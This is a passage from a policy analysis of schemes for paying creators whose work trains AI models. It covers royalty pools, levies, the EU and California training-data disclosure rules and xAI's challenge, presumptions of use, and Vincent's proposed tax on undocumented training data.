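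Farboodi and colleagues describe parts of their analysis as quite preliminary. They expect original creators to leave the market and AI models to get worse as a result, but they have not yet shown this. Their model assumes that creators can sell only to the AI company, which is a severe simplification. A novelist with an unusual voice earns her living from readers, and training income is a small addition. The penalty would matter most to creators whose readers have switched to AI, as may happen to writers of reference articles and technical answers.

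Farboodi and colleagues tentatively propose a collecting body that takes a small percentage of everyone's royalties and pays a bonus for originality, scaled to what the work cost to produce. A 10% deduction from the $10 billion pool would give original work $1 billion a year. The French levy already reserves a quarter of its money for culture, with a similar aim. But somebody has to score originality, and a score based on difference from the rest of the pool would reward nonsense. Members who produce similar work would also outnumber the rest and could vote to end the bonus. Farboodi and colleagues therefore consider giving more votes to members whose work is more distinctive, but the majority may reject that too.

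### Whether the two families compete for the same money

When AI labs fund both payments to contributors and payments to everyone, the two draw on the same revenue. A royalty is a business cost, so it reduces the profit that a government can tax or share. Under Sanders's bill, the public would take about 60% of a company's profit, so it would lose about 60 cents for every dollar of royalties that the company did not pass on to customers. It would recover some of that loss when the recipients paid income tax on their royalties.

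If the company passes the cost on, its customers pay, as in Peukert's model. A royalty, a token tax and a consumption tax could then all raise the subscription price.

The two kinds of scheme would charge partly different companies. Nvidia makes most of its money by selling chips, so a copyright royalty on AI models would take little from it directly, while a tax on profits or spending would reach much more. Targeted schemes are also cheap enough to run together. Paying an average of $10,000 a year to a million authors would cost $10 billion, and wage insurance for long-serving workers who lose their jobs would cost under $9 billion at recent rates of job loss. Together they would cost about 18% of the two labs' revenue. That is a heavy charge on companies that barely cover their costs, but general taxes could pay for the insurance.

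A pool of this size would make an immediate difference to authors. CREATe found that British writers earned £16,096 on average in 2018, so an extra $10,000 would raise that by roughly half. Median earnings were much lower than the average, and for many writers the payment would exceed all their other income from writing.

Raising household income in general would require a far larger revenue base. The median American household had an income of about $84,000 in 2024. Giving each of some 134 million households 1% of that, or $840, would cost about $113 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together take in. Raising that sum with a 10% charge would require a base of $1.1 trillion, about ten times the two companies' present revenue. At the same rate, paying each household 10% of median income would require a base of $11 trillion, roughly a third of the US economy.

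A base of $1.1 trillion is plausible. The two labs' combined revenue was under $18 billion in 2025 and has since grown sixfold, to a rate of $108 billion a year. But some of that revenue would come from replacing workers. The firm in the call-centre example spent $500,000 on AI to save $2 million in pay. If a quarter of the $1.1 trillion came from replacing workers at the same ratio, those workers would lose about $1.1 trillion a year in wages, ten times what the 10% charge would pay out to all households. Many would find other work, and customers would gain from lower prices, but an equal share of the charge would replace very little of the lost pay of those who stayed out of work.

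## What each scheme does to dataset disclosure and provenance

An illustrator who wants payment for her pictures first has to find out whether an AI company trained on them, and usually only the company knows. Its provenance records show where its data came from, who made it and on what terms the company got it. How well a company keeps those records, and whether it lets anyone see them, depends partly on how much money they could cost it. A full list of works increases what a company owes if it has to pay for each work, but not if it pays a tax on its sales.

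### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Twenty of the questions cover data, including the five largest sources of licensed data, how the company paid for them, and the name of its web crawler (the software that collects pages). Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

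The fall is partly due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition used new questions and added companies such as xAI, and the researchers had to look up the answers themselves for six companies. But Meta and OpenAI, which the index also covered in 2024, lost 29 and 14 points.

Companies that let anyone download their models do not necessarily reveal the data used to train them. Among these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more widely used, averaged 30.

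Many developers could not fully account for their data even if they wanted to. The Data Provenance Initiative, an MIT-led research group, audited more than 1,800 public datasets in 2023. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing about 70% of the time and wrong about half the time. The errors often made data look freer to use than its makers intended, and a lab that combines hundreds of these datasets inherits the errors.

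### The EU's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the mandatory six-page template, which the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers the model and its developer, the sources of data, and the steps taken to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules, could not impose fines until August 2, 2026.

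Developers who scrape data must name their crawlers, give the collection dates and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

Other parts of the template require much less detail. A developer gives the size of its text data by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises such broad ranges. For licensed material, the developer states only whether it has deals with rights holders and what kinds of content they cover. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers need to name private datasets from other third parties only if the datasets'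 existence is already public.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five, none from a major lab. By early December, their research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, but could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need them. The lab grades each summary on how clear and complete it is and on how useful it is to people who want to enforce their rights.

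| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias, a French start-up | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative, a public project | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades are the researchers' own and have no legal force, but some omissions are plain. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, the free collection of web pages, without saying which edition, so nobody could check which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods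 to filter illegal content. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, separate from the documents about its models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received them. One set of questions, about copyright and transparency, went mainly to companies that had published no summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks.

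Even if a developer complied fully, its list of domains might include the site where the illustrator posts her pictures, but it would not show which pictures the developer copied. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the AI Office will check whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether they used a particular work. The illustrator would have to prove in court that a developer used hers.

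### California's law and xAI's challenge

California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets since January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some of the 12 topics a summary must cover, including who owns or supplied the datasets, roughly how many items they hold, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law covers systems released since 2022 and has no exemption for small companies or open models.

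OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. It also gives the start of collection as around 2018. This summary appears to satisfy much of the law, but contributors can learn almost nothing from it.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the state is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and one judge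 asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, so the law remains in force.

If xAI wins, states would find it very hard to require a public list of works, because such a list is far more detailed than the summary California requires. They could probably still require confidential records, as tax offices do. A win would therefore do more harm to schemes that rely on rights holders checking a public list than to schemes in which an official checks the records.

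### Who gains from hiding the data

The payment schemes differ in the records they need and in what a developer gains by falsifying or withholding them.

| Scheme | Records needed | Who holds them | What the developer gains by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deals | The contract and the files delivered | Buyer and seller | Keeping the price confidential |
| Payment for each work | A list of every work used | The developer | Leaving works off the list |
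| Blanket licence for a share of revenue | Works used, or a proxy such as sales | The developer has the data, the society the catalogue | Hiding works outside the licence |
| Royalties on measured contribution | The full training data and the model | The developer | Steering the scores |
| Charge on data volume | The number of tokens | The developer | Understating the number |
| Levy or token tax | Sales accounts | The developer and its customers | Understating sales |
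| Public wealth fund | Share registers | The companies and the fund | Hiding anything that would lower the share price |
| General taxes and social insurance | Income and job records | Tax and benefits offices | Nothing that concerns training data |

**Payment for each work.** A developer saves money by leaving a work off its list if

q × D < L

L is what the developer owes for a listed work, D is what it would have to pay if the owner of a hidden work later proved the use, and q is the chance that the owner proves it. Suppose a listed book costs the developer $3,000 and a hidden one costs $30,000 if its owner wins in court. If one owner in 20 does so, hiding a book costs $1,500 on average, half the price of listing it.

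Current fines do little to change this. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, less than a tenth of what it agreed to pay over the pirated books. The settlement's public list of 482,460 books exists because authors sued and their lawyers obtained the company's records. It shows what Anthropic downloaded, which is not necessarily what it trained on.

Developers who publish their data also make themselves easier to sue. The German non-profit LAION publishes lists of links to the pictures in its datasets. A photographer found one of his own pictures among them and sued LAION in Hamburg. The court ruled for LAION and he appealed, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026). He would have had much more trouble suing a company that kept its list private.

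Payment for each work also gives contributors a reason to keep better records, since they need to prove which works are theirs, but it rewards false claims too. Someone could generate thousands of pictures in an afternoon and register them all. Most European collecting societies have no tool for detecting AI-generated work and rely on members to declare it, according to the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025).

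**Private deals.** The buyer and seller both know exactly which files changed hands, so these deals produce some of the best provenance records. But outsiders rarely see the records, and surveys found no price for most deals. A publisher that accepted a low price does not want its next customer to know, and a lab may not want to draw attention to a licensing market that could weaken its fair-use defence. Authors whose work the publisher sold often cannot check whether they received their share.

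Under a **blanket licence**, a lab that pays a society a fixed share of its revenue has permission to use members' books, so disclosing which ones it used neither raises its fee nor creates new liability. A voluntary licence doesn't cover non-members' works, however, and a lab that published its whole list would give non-members evidence for a lawsuit. A statutory licence would remove that risk.

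Collecting societies could negotiate better if they could see the data AI companies use. In the Council's questionnaire, they named these companies' lack of transparency more often than any other challenge, and said it made licences harder to negotiate.

**Measured contribution and data volume.** Researchers cannot measure how much a source influenced a model without the training data, so an independent evaluator would need fuller access than any law now requires. Even with that access, the lab can influence the scores. A charge based on data volume requires only a token count.

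**Levies and general taxes.** A levy gives a company no reason to hide which works it used, because the amount it owes does not depend on them. The company might still keep its records closed, because it could face copyright suits. Senftleben's levy and Raghavan and Schneier's fee would largely remove that legal risk, since both would come with permission to train.

But under a levy, a company that owes nothing for particular works and cannot be sued over them has no financial reason to record them. Patients may still want to know whether a model was trained on their medical notes, and researchers need to know whether a lab trained its model on questions from the tests it reports. No company in the index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and those tests. A government that chose a levy would need a separate disclosure law, which would be easier to enforce because honesty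 would cost developers less.

**Public wealth funds.** Under Sanders's bill, directors appointed by the fund could ask to see a lab's training records without a lawsuit or a regulator's formal request. But the fund would own half the company, so officials would also have a reason to leave the records closed. If the records led to damages of $1.5 billion, the fund's shares would lose about $750 million, and residents' payments would eventually shrink.

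### Presuming that a work was used

Normally, an illustrator who sues an AI developer has to prove that it used her pictures, though the evidence is on the developer's computers. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer used them unless the developer shows otherwise.

The European Parliament asked the Commission in March 2026 to propose such a presumption for any generative model on the EU market whose developer had not fully met the resolution's transparency duties. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee text behind the resolution, calls for developers to list every protected work used for training or retrieval. The EU's intellectual property office could hold the lists and notify the owners. A developer that lost in court would also pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. Without that rule,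 almost nobody would sue over a single picture.

Voss's draft had proposed a presumption that developers could not rebut. That would have amounted to a penalty for poor paperwork, since a developer would have been liable even if it could prove it had never used a work.

A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights body separate from the EU, proposed a similar rule in April. Its draft asks member states to presume that a commercial AI system was trained on copyrighted material if the developer has not met the transparency rules. If nobody can get access to the data, creators would receive payment based on an independent valuation. Under a bill that French senators introduced in December 2025, the presumption would not depend on what the developer has disclosed, but the copyright owner would need some evidence that makes the use likely, such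 as output that resembles the work.

A presumption raises q in the formula above. If half the owners of hidden books could win instead of one in 20, hiding a book would cost $15,000 on average, and the developer would save money by listing it for $3,000. The effect is much weaker for people who never sue, including nearly all forum users. Collecting societies that sued on their members' behalf would help only those members.

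The presumption also establishes only that the developer used the work, not that the use was illegal. If the EU's text-mining exception covers training, the presumption would mainly help owners who had opted out or whose work came from a pirate site. In the United States, it would do little for authors if higher courts agreed that training on lawfully acquired books is fair use.

The Parliament's condition of full compliance could also expose careful developers to the presumption. If a company listed 99% of the works it used, the missing 1% would let any owner invoke the presumption, including owners whose work the company had never copied. The company could easily search its data for a novel, but proving that it never held a cropped or recoloured version of a drawing is much harder.

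### Vincent's tax on undocumented data

In June 2026 Vincent proposed applying a presumption through the tax system. He assumes that any very capable AI model has drawn heavily on data that people produced in common, such as Wikipedia, public web pages, open-source code and records of what users click. A company that profits from the model would owe tax on a share of its economic rent unless it could show that the model's abilities came from other data. The amount subject to tax is

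B = R × s × (1 − e)

Here R is the rent, s is the share presumed to come from common data, and e is the fraction of the model's useful training data that the company can account for. In Vincent's example, the rent is $10 billion and the presumed share is 50%, so a company with no documentation owes tax on $5 billion. If it shows that half of the useful data came from licensed or similarly governed sources, the taxable amount drops to $2.5 billion.

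Vincent calls the 50% a placeholder. More capable models would face a higher rate, so their makers would have to account for more data to avoid it. To claim a reduction, a company would

1. list its datasets;
2. label each by how it got the data, for example by licence or from the public domain;
3. supply evidence for the labels, such as contracts;
4. show how much it used each dataset and at which stage of training;
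5. run experiments showing that those datasets produced the abilities in question.

Independent auditors would review the evidence, and tax authorities would set the rules. The first three steps largely overlap with existing EU requirements. Companies that rely on common data could also earn reductions by supporting its sources, for instance by paying Wikipedia's operator for access.

Vincent does not fix a tax rate on the remaining amount. If it were 40%, documenting half the data would save the company $1 billion a year, and documenting each further percentage point would save $20 million. The company would therefore have ample reason to keep records for data it already has rights to.

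The saving is a weak reason to buy new licences. If a model's training text runs to 15 trillion tokens, one percentage point is 150 billion tokens, or about 1.1 million books. Spread over that many books, a saving of $20 million is about $18 each, while Microsoft paid $5,000 for each HarperCollins title. Books would count for more than ordinary web pages, because Vincent would credit data for its effect rather than its length, but weighting books as GPT-3's training mixture did would raise the figure only to about $28.

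The tax also depends on rent, and the labs still report operating losses. If officials concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic earned no rent, neither would owe anything or have any reason to document its data. Vincent would tax any company that profits from the models, not only their makers, but a cloud company that resells a model does not hold its training records.

### Synthetic data, trade secrets and auditors

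A lab can train a new model on text generated by an older model that was trained on a novel. The novel is then not in the new model's training data, so the lab could list its sources honestly and rebut a presumption that it used the novel. The novel's owner would have to bring a claim over the older model, if that model is still on the market.

Vincent would make synthetic data inherit the status of the data behind it. Suppose a company trains a model on 40% fully licensed text and 60% synthetic text, and has documented only 20% of the data behind the model that wrote the synthetic part. The new model's documented share is

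0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

In Vincent's example, the company would then owe tax on $2.4 billion. Without the inheritance rule, it could count the synthetic text as its own product and owe nothing. The rule works as long as the company has the older model's records, but much synthetic text comes from other companies' models, and those companies have no duty to hand over their records.

The experiments that Vincent requires create a second loophole when datasets overlap. If a lab licenses one of two near-identical newspapers and scrapes the other, a leave-one-out test will assign almost no value to the scraped one, and the lab can argue that the licensed one accounts for the whole effect. An auditor would have to insist on Shapley values, which take many more training runs.

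**Trade secrets.** xAI argues that even a partial list of sources would show rivals what to collect. CAIDP, a policy group that supports California's law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from other people. The objection is strong for the names of books and websites, but weaker for the proportions in which a lab mixes them and how it filters them, which can take years of experiments to get right.

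The Parliament's committee text leaves this unsettled. It states that information about the third-party content a developer used is not a trade secret under EU law, but it also asks the Commission to take "due account" of trade secrets when it requires records of web crawling. If developers gave the lists to the intellectual property office, and the office notified only the owners concerned, the mixture would be protected and the illustrator would still learn about her pictures. Vincent's tax could protect secrets more easily, since auditors can work in confidence. But if only the auditors saw the evidence, contributors would learn no more than they do from private deals.

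**Auditors.** In the example above, an auditor who accepts another 10% of the data as documented saves the company $200 million a year. If the company chose and paid its auditors, it would favour lenient ones, as banks before 2008 could take their mortgage securities to whichever agency gave the best rating. Vincent acknowledges that the scheme fails if companies capture the auditors. A tax authority could assign auditors at random and pay them from the tax. Courts, which would apply the presumption of use, are harder for one company to capture, but they decide one dispute at a time and take years.

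### Small and open developers

Small developers have handled the EU's training-data summary better than the largest labs. In March 2026, before the largest labs had published any summaries, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, on Tech Policy Press, argued that if overburdened smaller organisations could do the paperwork, well-funded labs could too. The top grades went to small teams that release their models openly. However, Pleias trains on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it has little to hide and unusually clean records. A small company that starts from Common Crawl would find the same form much harder to complete.

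An itemised list is a far heavier duty than a six-page summary, and the committee behind the Parliament's resolution would also impose it on deployers, the companies that use a model in their own products. A ten-person firm that built a product on DeepSeek's open model would have only what DeepSeek publishes about the training data, so it could not search that data if an author invoked the presumption. The Council of Europe draft applies only to commercial systems, but it would still cover this firm.

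Vincent's tax spares developers that earn no rent, and he suggests protections for small, open and non-profit projects. Small companies that do earn rent could still pay a larger share of it in tax than large ones. With a rent of $2 million, a 50% presumed share and a 40% tax, a company would owe $400,000. If the experiments and the audit cost $1 million, it would pay the tax in full, while a rival with $10 billion of rent could easily afford the audit and could halve its bill. Auditors could accept simpler evidence from small firms, such as licences without experiments.

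Exempting open models would create another gap if a large company could avoid the tax by building a closed product on one. Vincent would not allow this, so the company would need the open developer's records to claim a reduction. Well-documented open models would then be worth more to commercial users than poorly documented ones, and their developers could charge for the records.
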